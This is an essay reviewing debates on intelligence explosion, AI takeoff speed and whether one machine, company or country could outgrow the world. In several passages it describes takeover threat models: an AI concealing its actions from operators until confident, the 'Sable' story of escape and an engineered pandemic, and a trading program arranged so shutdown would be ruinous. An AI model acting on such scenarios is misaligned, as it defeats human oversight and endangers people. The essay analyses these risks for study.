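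In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) takes a position between Chollet's and Yudkowsky's. He agrees with Chollet that the people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, but he rejects the claim that science advances at a constant pace. Physicists use computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers, so scientific progress speeds up further progress. Yudkowsky partly agrees with Chollet about the recent record, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to find inside a single unified agent. A million copies of one machine might avoid conflicts of interest, but they would still have to divide up the work and pass on the results, which is the purpose of much human bureaucracy.

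Barak also says that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Such a population would be a social intelligence in every sense Chollet cares about, and one company could own all of it.

### A machine that begins with the library

Chollet's isolated child is a poor model for AI systems that learn from human writing. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn has to start from nothing, while a machine can copy knowledge directly, and he asks why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet". Developers have since done something close to this by training language models on vast amounts of text. Such a model starts with much of what civilisation has written down, so it doesn't need to repeat thousands of years of discovery before it can compete.

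Some of the strongest support for this reply comes from writers who reject the idea of a single runaway mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) borrow the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of a "cultural ratchet", which lets knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all. They describe a large language model as that ratchet in computational form, with every parameter a compressed trace of human communication. If they are right, such a model already contains much of the civilisation that a machine would have to match.

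But much useful know-how was never written down, and the written part is available to everyone. Ten competing developers can train ten models on nearly the same books and web pages. This puts all the models far ahead of a person without tools, but it gives none of them a lead over the others. A lead would have to come from something the others lack, such as private data, more computing power or a better training method. Civilisation also keeps producing new knowledge, and a machine that relies on people's discoveries to stay up to date is still part of the system Chollet describes.

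### Growth like a city

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research group, expect an intelligence explosion but think it will be social. They call the picture of one giant mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions, and later trillions, of AI agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

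Evans and colleagues treat several earlier changes as intelligence explosions, each of which came from a new kind of group. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues expect the next such change to come from groups that combine people and AI. They recommend designing institutions for these groups, including government AI systems that audit companies' AI systems, and they worry that policies against a single dominant mind would target a technology that may never exist.

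The history supports Evans and colleagues' claim that intelligence grows when groups become larger and better organised, but it doesn't show that all groups become more intelligent together. States with writing and bureaucracy conquered many societies that had neither. Evans and colleagues themselves note that a corporation or a state can act as a single body that no member fully controls. They also describe AI agents that copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and combine the results. If the copies all pursue the same aims, together they are a single machine.

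### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also appeal to an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-authored. The paper studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Its hypothesis was that these models reason better partly because the steps resemble a conversation between different points of view, which it calls a "society of thought".

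Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for conversational behaviour in the written steps. After adjusting for length and for the problem, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask questions and then answer them than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same origins, and about 21 points more likely to change perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart were larger, at 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who kept checking the others' assumptions.

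Gemini might have detected voices that weren't there, so Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86, where 1 is perfect). It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

To see whether the conversation helps, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked one that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They then strengthened or weakened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to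 54.8% when they strengthened the feature and fell to 23.8% when they weakened it. Strengthening it also produced more questions, disagreement and checking of answers.

Kim and colleagues found further evidence in a training experiment. They rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its output contained more self-questioning and self-contradiction. Before this training, they also gave some models example dialogues and others single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen model given dialogues was right about 38% of the time, against 28% for the one given single-voice solutions. For another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

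*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed review on the forum LessWrong, finds the training experiments convincing but points out several limits. Strengthening the surprise feature might improve reasoning and increase conversation without one causing the other. The two Qwen models ended up almost equally accurate, so the dialogues mainly sped up Qwen's learning. In the statistical analysis, social behaviour accounts for only about 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. Evans and colleagues claim more when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage.

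It is also unclear what the voices are. They might be figures of speech that happen to help with reasoning, or distinct reasoners represented inside the network. The conversation might be a by-product of combining several hypotheses into one answer. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the models contain something like a group or one mind that simulates a group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the second reading. In *Import AI 444* (2026), he takes the study as evidence that models must represent other perspectives, and even other minds, to solve hard problems.

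On either reading, the study is weak evidence against the possibility of a single runaway machine. All the voices come from one network, which was rewarded as a whole and gives one answer. If reasoning needs disagreement between points of view, DeepSeek-R1 seems to get at least some of that disagreement without a second model or a human colleague. That removes one reason to think a machine must remain part of a wider society.

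Outside partners could still help a model that argues with itself. Its internal voices learned from the same data, so they may share mistakes, and none of them can supply the result of an experiment the model has never seen. Kim and colleagues did not compare such a model with a team of different models, or of people and models, using the same amount of computing power. If the mixed team kept winning as the single model improved, Evans and colleagues would have much better evidence that intelligence belongs to societies.

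## The case that one machine pulls away from everyone

For thousands of years, people have used their discoveries to make further discoveries, but always with the same kind of brain. Farming fed more people and science gave them better tools, yet nobody could use these gains to build a larger cortex or quicker neurons. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that past growth is therefore a poor guide to a machine that can redesign itself. If the machine can use the results of its thinking to think better, he expects much steeper growth than anything in human history.

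### From one discovery to the next

Suppose a machine becomes about as good at AI research as the people who built it, and discovers how to make its own software 10% more efficient. It can install the improvement the same afternoon and do its next piece of research with a better mind. A human researcher who makes the same discovery can publish or sell it, but she still thinks at the same speed as before. Twenty-five such discoveries would make the machine about eleven times as efficient, and fifty would make it more than a hundred times as efficient.

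Hall would advise the machine to sell the discovery. This is plainly right for some goods. Yudkowsky's example is Stephen King, who does better to sell a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than to keep it to himself. But a discovery that quickly leads to others may be worth most to whoever exploits it first. A machine that made one would have no reason to sell it to a rival with different aims, even for a billion dollars, if it could earn more by keeping the discovery secret for a short while.

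The machine can also copy itself. In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that in the short term, twice the money buys enough computers to run twice as many copies. A program that began on one personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, and it could rent the computers from a cloud company without waiting for delivery. It might also take over other people's computers. Bostrom thinks buying more hardware might easily multiply a project's computing power by a thousand or more, depending on how much it had at first, and custom chips might multiply it by another ten to a hundred.

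Much of this depends on the machine starting small. Bostrom notes that a program that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to multiply, and frontier models are closer to that case, since developers already train and run them in enormous data centres. Tomasik had predicted that companies and armies would invest massively in AI before it reached the human level. He thought any later surge in funding might multiply the hardware by 10 or perhaps 50. A 50-fold increase would give a project 50 human-level AIs instead of one, which he did not find obviously important.

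A similar problem affects Bostrom's example of a machine that learns to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at electronic speed. Within weeks it masters the Library of Congress and knows far more than any person. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why an earlier machine that read slightly less well would not already have read most of the internet. Tomasik raises the same objection, and events have supported it. Developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could match people at most kinds of work.

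The argument from speed is harder to dismiss. Tomasik calculates that a human-level AI thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person would do the work of 10,000 engineers, if output rises in proportion to thinking speed. He expects the world to have far more AI developers than that by then, but with enough hardware the machine could copy itself until it outnumbered them. Yudkowsky offers a reason to think that faster minds would speed up research. Most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that human thinking is the bottleneck in most fields. In astronomy and particle physics, the instruments are the bottleneck, so nobody would leave them idle all night.

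Tomasik thinks speed and copying are perhaps the best arguments for a takeoff that looks fast to people. But they are advantages of digital minds over biological ones. Any wealthy and technically capable group close behind the leader could also run fast copies, so these advantages wouldn't by themselves put one machine ahead of the others. He also cites Hanson's view that faster minds would cause a single jump in output, but not necessarily faster growth afterwards.

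### A simple model and its problems

Tomasik sets out the usual reasoning as two differential equations before explaining why he distrusts them. Let *I* be the intelligence of AI systems at time *t*, and *I*₀ its starting value. As long as people design the systems, and the people's engineering ability stays constant, intelligence rises by the same amount each year:

d*I*/d*t* = *c*, so *I* = *I*₀ + *ct*

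Once the systems design themselves, the rate of improvement depends on how intelligent they already are:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, so *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*)

Growth is linear in the first case and exponential in the second. Many arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on this change, but Tomasik points out that the constants might matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose *I* starts at 100 and human designers add 10 a year. If *k* is 0.05, machines that design themselves improve by only 5 in the first year and take about 25 years to catch up with where human designers would have got them. If *k* is 0.5, the machines are ahead from the start, and after ten years they reach nearly 15,000, compared with 200 under human design.

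Exponential growth can also be very slow. Yudkowsky's example is productivity in rich countries, which on one estimate grew by 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, productivity takes more than ninety years to double.

Tomasik also asks why improvement should be proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get harder. Bostrom allows for this by defining the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving a system ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). If all the effort comes from the system itself and is proportional to its intelligence, the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. In the table, every system's intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

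| How hard further improvement is | Equation | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets easier in proportion to intelligence | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1*I*² | 2.0 | 10 |
| Stays the same | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1*I* | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Gets harder in proportion to intelligence | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gets harder with the square of intelligence | d*I*/d*t* = 0.1/*I* | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The first system would become infinitely intelligent after ten years, which only means that the equation must stop applying before then. In the third, self-improvement produces the same linear growth as human design. The four systems are still fairly close together after five years, so people watching the early stages might not be able to tell which kind they had. (Economists try to find out by measuring the returns to research.)

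Tomasik quotes Hanson for evidence that problems get harder. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose over the last century without accelerating. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law did not speed up, because the engineers' design tasks got harder too.

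Tomasik's most original objection is that the change from human design to self-design could slow progress. Improving something much less intelligent than yourself is usually easier than improving an equal. People have been far more intelligent than the AI systems they worked on, so AI should already have been "exploding". Progress should get harder once AI has no smarter designer. He compares AI to a company that can copy the market leader's products while it catches up. The objection is somewhat weaker now because Tomasik assumed that people understand the source code of the systems they improve. Nobody can read the billions of parameters in a modern language model that way, and a machine might learn to.

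He also points out that the world economy already uses its output to increase its output, without growing at an astounding rate. Katja Grace similarly asks why we should expect an explosion from intelligence when people can invest money to get more money and that produces only steady growth. One reply is that improving one's own mind is a new field of investment. Modern growth looks steady to people who live with it, but it would look explosive to anyone from a premodern society. This explains how a new kind of investment could raise the growth rate, but not by how much or whose growth rate would rise.

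### A nuclear pile and an ape

Yudkowsky agrees that nobody knows the size of the returns. He illustrates how much their size matters with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows. In Fermi's pile that average was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because some neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given an average of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

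Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. If returns on extra thinking shrink quickly, millions of copies of a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's would achieve only slightly more than one copy, and hardly anyone would pay to build them. If returns are just high enough to sustain growth, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which is roughly Hanson's view. If they are much higher, the first machine to reach that point might improve enormously before anyone else does. Having to wait for new chip factories would slow a machine's improvement, much as late neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile, but a machine that can rewrite its own software or rent existing computers does not have to wait. Yudkowsky offers the pile only as an illustration, because a nuclear chain reaction involves no intelligence.

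Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each improvement in brains required exponentially more design effort, the later steps should have taken evolution far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also notes that only humans build nuclear reactors, even though humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures.

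In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano answers the point about chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things, so that ability could jump suddenly as a by-product of something else. AI developers do select for usefulness, which makes a smooth rise in usefulness more likely. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky replies that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have produced a mind general enough for nuclear physics. He thinks an AI project might come across a similar change.

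This is a good reason to take jumps seriously, but a weaker reason to expect a single winner. Tomasik notes that no early human was vastly more intelligent than their parents, so even this change spread through a population in small steps. *Superintelligence 8*, from Grace's reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who accuses Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, and of ignoring the much greater growth in brains that came before humans.

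### Why no country runs away

If knowledge helps people find more knowledge, the most advanced country should pull further and further ahead of the others. That hasn't happened, which seems to show that self-reinforcing growth doesn't produce a runaway leader. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and answers that knowledge spreads across borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. China was growing faster because it could import knowledge from richer countries more easily than they had discovered it.

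Early humans' genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, so chimpanzees fell further behind instead of catching up. Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving machine could resemble early humans more than it resembles a country. Its improvements would be changes to its own code, which it could keep to itself.

He lists conditions that would make growth more concentrated. Only a few projects would lead, and they would publish little of their research. Their systems would differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless to another. The leading machine would pass the critical point because of an idea nobody else had, and it could use more and more hardware without splitting into parts with separate aims. Growth would be distributed if many projects had similar systems and a machine gained more by selling its innovations than by hiding them.

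Even a short lead might be enough if capability grew fast. Yudkowsky considers a rival seven days behind. If capability doubled every day, the leader would be 128 times as capable. In his most extreme example, which he doesn't find plausible, discovering a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds later. The rival would almost certainly not find the same trick within those five seconds, whatever the other conditions.

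Yudkowsky expects concentrated growth mainly because he expects very high returns. To a lesser degree, he also relied on AI systems being varied and incompatible, as they were in 2013. That support has weakened, since most leading language models now share a basic design. He had already conceded to Hanson that he took distributed growth more seriously after open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared ideas.

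He is right that knowledge need not leak out of a machine as it leaks out of a country. But until the machine escapes human control, it belongs to a developer, whose employees can change jobs or talk to their friends. Spies can steal the code, and customers can study what the machine produces. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds that rivals might not need a leak, because they start from the same published science and may make the same breakthrough soon afterwards. Wu also reports Bostrom's reply that rivals who learn of a better approach still need time to switch to it. The leader might win in the meantime, but only if it was growing fast enough.

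### Effort aimed at one system

Bostrom has another answer to the objection that the world is too big to outgrow. The outside world may have more research capability than any one project, but most of it isn't aimed at improving the project's system.

Suppose the world has 1,000 units of AI research effort and one project has 10 of them. Of the other 990, only 5 produce anything the project can use, because the rest go into other kinds of systems or into results that other companies keep secret. The project then supplies two-thirds of the effort that improves its own system, although it has only 1% of the world's total. At first, the project's human staff may do most of that work. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort that improves it, it has passed what Bostrom calls the "crossover". From then on, whenever the system gets better at research, the main source of effort improving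 it grows.

This is a reply to the view that a small project must always depend mainly on the rest of the world for its progress. It doesn't show that the project would outgrow the rest of the world, because the other 985 units are still improving something. They might belong to 98 similar projects, each passing its own crossover at about the same time. For the first project to pull ahead, its concentrated effort must produce faster growth than its rivals' does.

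Tomasik thinks the argument depends on how much progress a given number of people can make. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, took about 15 people about four years, or 60 person-years of work. But those people used tools that millions of others had developed, and Watson was a tiny advance compared with an AI that could take over the world. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a forum post about the tendency to credit big projects to single inventors, gives the very different example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and involved over 100,000 people.

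Neither example settles how much effort a decisive lead in AI would take, but copying weakens Tomasik's reply. A company that could run 100,000 copies of a competent AI researcher would have a workforce the size of the Manhattan Project without hiring anyone. It would still need to get its copies before its competitors got theirs. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* complains that Bostrom never estimates how large a project's effort would become or where the crossover lies. The commenter says at least one of the two would have to be unusual for AI to differ from other technologies.

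### What large groups lose

The size of the world economy may also overstate people's combined ability to work on a problem. Yudkowsky starts from a crude estimate that seven billion human brains together perform about 10^26 operations a second. If people could combine their thinking perfectly, a machine with much less computing power could not compete. But people have to communicate by speech and writing, and they spend years at school learning what others already know. Most aren't scientists, and those who are must sleep and deal with bureaucracy.

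A machine's copies could avoid some of this waste. One copy could study a problem for an hour and then pass its exact state of mind to a hundred others, each of which would continue in a different direction, whereas people can only explain what they have been thinking. Vadim Kosoy makes a similar point in a comment on Sotala's post, where he argues that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its size.

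Yudkowsky accepts that part of his evidence, Kasparov's chess match against thousands of people, is much weaker than he had thought. He learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' forum, while they had no access to his thoughts.

Yudkowsky also relies on the history of science. He sees no more progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. If he is right, perhaps the problems got harder, or perhaps each discovery has to wait for the one before it. In either case, a machine would gain about as little from running a million copies of itself as we have from adding scientists. But Yudkowsky mainly blames bureaucracy, as he later did in his reply to Chollet, and a machine might escape that. He admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. Tomasik expects computers to divide work better than people do, but he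 thinks some overhead would remain and some tasks cannot be divided at all.

An invented formula shows how much coordination losses could matter. Suppose a group's power is its size raised to some exponent, where an exponent of 1 means no losses. With an exponent of 0.9, eight billion people would have the power of about 820 million working without losses. With an exponent of 0.5, they would have the power of about 90,000. A machine that lost nothing to coordination could then match them with about 90,000 copies, each as capable as one person.

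The formula covers only people, but the rest of the world also has AI systems. If copies of one machine can share their thoughts perfectly, copies of its competitors can too. Easy coordination may explain how machines could overtake humanity, but it doesn't explain how one machine would overtake the others, unless it had many more copies or the rival systems could not work together.

### Overpowering the world without outproducing it

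The argument so far has required the machine to become more capable than everyone else combined, but it might take control of the world while producing only a small share of the world's output. A robber can likewise take a bank's money without first building a bigger bank.

Yudkowsky expects something like this. Christiano, by contrast, predicts in "Takeoff Speeds" that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double, so people would notice the change well before the fastest growth began. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, Yudkowsky says he expects the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, so people would never see a period of extremely fast growth.

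He gives two main reasons. First, regulations and slow institutions prevent new technology from affecting the economy quickly. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, for example, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. Second, a dangerous AI would have reason to wait until it was very confident of hiding everything it did. If it could hide only 95%, it would do nothing suspicious, because its operators might notice the other 5%. A small improvement in its ability could therefore cause a sudden change in its behaviour.

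Christiano replies that merely very powerful AIs would come before an incredibly powerful one, and would already have transformed the world, including its armies. Yudkowsky doubts that almost the same technology has almost the same effect. He asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value. Events since 2021 have given each view some support. Companies have built large businesses on AI that cannot overpower anyone, as Christiano's view would suggest, but the world economy has still grown at an ordinary rate, which fits Yudkowsky's.

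A machine might even take control without being generally intelligent. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagines a stock-trading program that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. Another, under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, uses the Italian mafia as a model. The mafia runs legitimate businesses, but it also controls parts of the police and damages the rest, which makes it harder for its opponents to act together. An AI that did this would face less effective opposition. If the rest of the world is a hundred times as strong as the machine but can coordinate only a hundredth of that strength, the two are evenly matched.

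### Cortés and Pizarro

People who think a small force could take over the world often cite the Spanish conquest of America. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a page from a history textbook, says that Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. Within about two years he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had some 40,000 men nearby. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* adds that the Spanish collected a huge ransom in gold for Atahualpa but still executed him in 1533. Cortés and Pizarro each had fewer soldiers and less wealth than the empire he attacked.

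One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* argues that two such victories can hardly be a fluke. Another replies that the Spanish succeeded by seizing the rulers and by accidentally bringing diseases to which they were immune. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* supports the point about disease. It attributes Cortés's victory as much to the smallpox that killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlan in 1521 as to Spanish arms and strategy.

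Disease cannot explain every case. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized the ports of Hormuz, Goa and Malacca for Portugal with small forces, even though people there had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But he took only ports, not whole empires. Other small expeditions failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led a few hundred men into Florida, and only four of those who marched inland reached Mexico alive.

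The Spanish also had many local allies, who hoped to free themselves from the Aztecs or to win a civil war among the Incas. Critics say this makes "a few hundred men" misleading. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answers that an AI would have allies too. He imagines a third world war between human factions, one of which relies on an AI for strategic advice, that ends with the AI somehow in charge.

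Kokotajlo's answer seems right. The Spanish joined one side of a divided country and ended up ruling both sides, rather than defeating the combined population of Mexico. The conquests therefore support the claim that a small group can gain control by leading a large coalition, but not that it can beat everyone else at once. The Aztecs also knew very little about Europeans before Cortés arrived. People will probably have years of experience with AI before any system could attempt a takeover, and they will have other AI systems to help them. But a machine could be better than Cortés at finding allies and deceiving them.

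### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, brought this kind of argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. They don't claim to know how, but they illustrate one possibility with a story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes its developer's control, obtains money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease. It doesn't need to produce more than the rest of the world before it acts, as long as nobody stops it in time.

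Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people get only one real attempt to make such a system safe. Developers can learn from their mistakes only until an AI is able to kill everyone, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on the first one with that ability.

Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, disputed this in a review there the same year. She objected that the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one, and what they learn is more likely to apply to it.

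Gradual progress wouldn't remove the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because some system would still be the first that could win. But it would probably make winning harder, because people would already have studied that system's predecessors and would have other AI systems almost as capable, though those systems might not side with people.

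## Other ways the rest of the world could fall behind

Even if nearly all of Hall's and Hanson's arguments against a lone runaway machine are right, most of the world could still fall behind one country or company, or behind machines as a group.

### A country that grows faster because it is larger

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is a tentative essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It considers whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

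Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Forethought expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country could then use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce more output, so its growth would speed up. Forethought notes, however, that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

The essay illustrates this with the equation

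*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that two blocs share neither goods nor technology, and that the larger one starts with 60% of world output and grows by 3% a year at first.

| Years from now | Output of the larger bloc | Output of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
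|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the gap opens in the last few years, and by year 33 the larger economy is doubling every two months. Like the fastest-growing system in Bostrom's model, it would soon become infinitely large, so the result depends on when the acceleration stops. If growth hit a limit in year 20, the larger bloc would have 69% of the world economy, far short of domination.

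Growth wouldn't have to become quite that fast, though. In a footnote to its LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth, that is a lead of about 14 years. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once economies double every two years, 14 years is enough time for seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

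### More than half the world

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world on its own, the other countries could form a trading bloc with the remaining 75%, which would grow faster. So Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

The essay's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would go from a third of their combined size to eight-thirds, which would raise its share of world output from 25% to about 73%. The same relative growth would take China's share from about 20% to two-thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, because its rise took four centuries and added seven percentage points, whereas the United States would have to add almost fifty.

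An alliance could get there more easily. According to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, but its figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%. Without Australia, the alliance would have 49%.

No country or alliance makes everything it needs, and computer chips are especially hard to make without trade. Forethought describes a scenario in which trade ends suddenly and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level, leaving the leader's share of world output unchanged. Forethought thinks a gradual separation is more likely, because the leader's economy could keep growing throughout.

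### Copying

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader, as Japan and China did when they were catching up. In AI, OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 then built on American training methods.

Sales would spread technology further. An American company with superhuman AI would want customers in Germany, because Germany has factories and skilled workers for the AI to direct. The first advanced robots might therefore come from German factories, and if those robots could build more robots, they would keep multiplying there. Competition between American AI companies might leave most of the profit with the German firms. The US government could ban these sales, but a ban would make the United States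 poorer in the short run and give Chinese AI companies more customers.

The essay concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, an American-led alliance would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that seized power in the United States and used obedient AI systems to run the government might also try to outgrow the rest of the world.

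In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant, evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks this overestimates how quickly others could copy the leader. If the leader advances at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere will still need months to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. The author replies that the engineers would have AI too, which should speed up copying at least as much as inventing.

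By the end of the exchange, they disagree mainly about how good the other countries' AI would be. The author estimates that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Copying could then be too slow. But software progress must eventually run out, and the countries behind would get almost equally good AI soon afterwards. If building the new factories and robots took many more years, they would still have time to catch up.

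A winning alliance might also have trouble staying together. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Forethought answers that a shared ideology could hold the winners together, or that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. Having a national government helps a country more than an alliance, because the US government can't prevent Japan from leaving.

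Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that briefly had 90% of world output could use its lead to claim 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, and it would keep them even after its competitors caught up in technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could claim nearly everything, because other countries would have good reason to stop it.

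### A company that trades its way to the top

Forethought thinks a single company is less likely to succeed than a country, but still calls the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's capacity for mental work. It would also need more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this capital.

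Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital nine months before a competitor catches up with its AI. If that capital doubles every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion. But the author expects physical capital to double about once a year just after human-level AI arrives, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, the author rates the company's chances somewhat higher, because it would start building after a burst of software progress, with much more capable AI, but would still bet against the company.

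Kokotajlo is more confident and describes how trade could make it possible. The company would sell drugs, video games, software and advice, and spend the money on raw materials and labour. It would use these to build a robot economy that could eventually sustain itself. It would keep its best AI and machines and sell only the second-best. Once the robot economy was large enough, the company would no longer need customers or money.

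This company follows Hall's advice to specialise and trade, at least at first. But Hall expected an AI to keep buying from firms like Intel, whereas this company buys things to replace its suppliers.

The suppliers might charge a high price for that. ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the company could buy ASML, steal its data or hire away its suppliers. In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the author doubts that theft would work, because firms like ASML keep their secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads. But if the company could sabotage the runner-up, waiting would no longer help ASML. Foreign governments could also tax any robot factories on their territory, as long as the company had to obey them.

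Another point in the discussion is that a country as a whole pulls ahead only if its government stops the best AI from crossing the border. If one American project keeps its best AI to itself, the project wins rather than the United States. If the project sells its AI to everyone, American firms have no obvious advantage over German ones.

### Deterrence and the nuclear monopoly

Other people might respond with force. A company that was about to own most of the world's industry would alarm its own government, which could seize its factories. A country in that position would be harder to coerce, but many other countries have armies and some have nuclear weapons.

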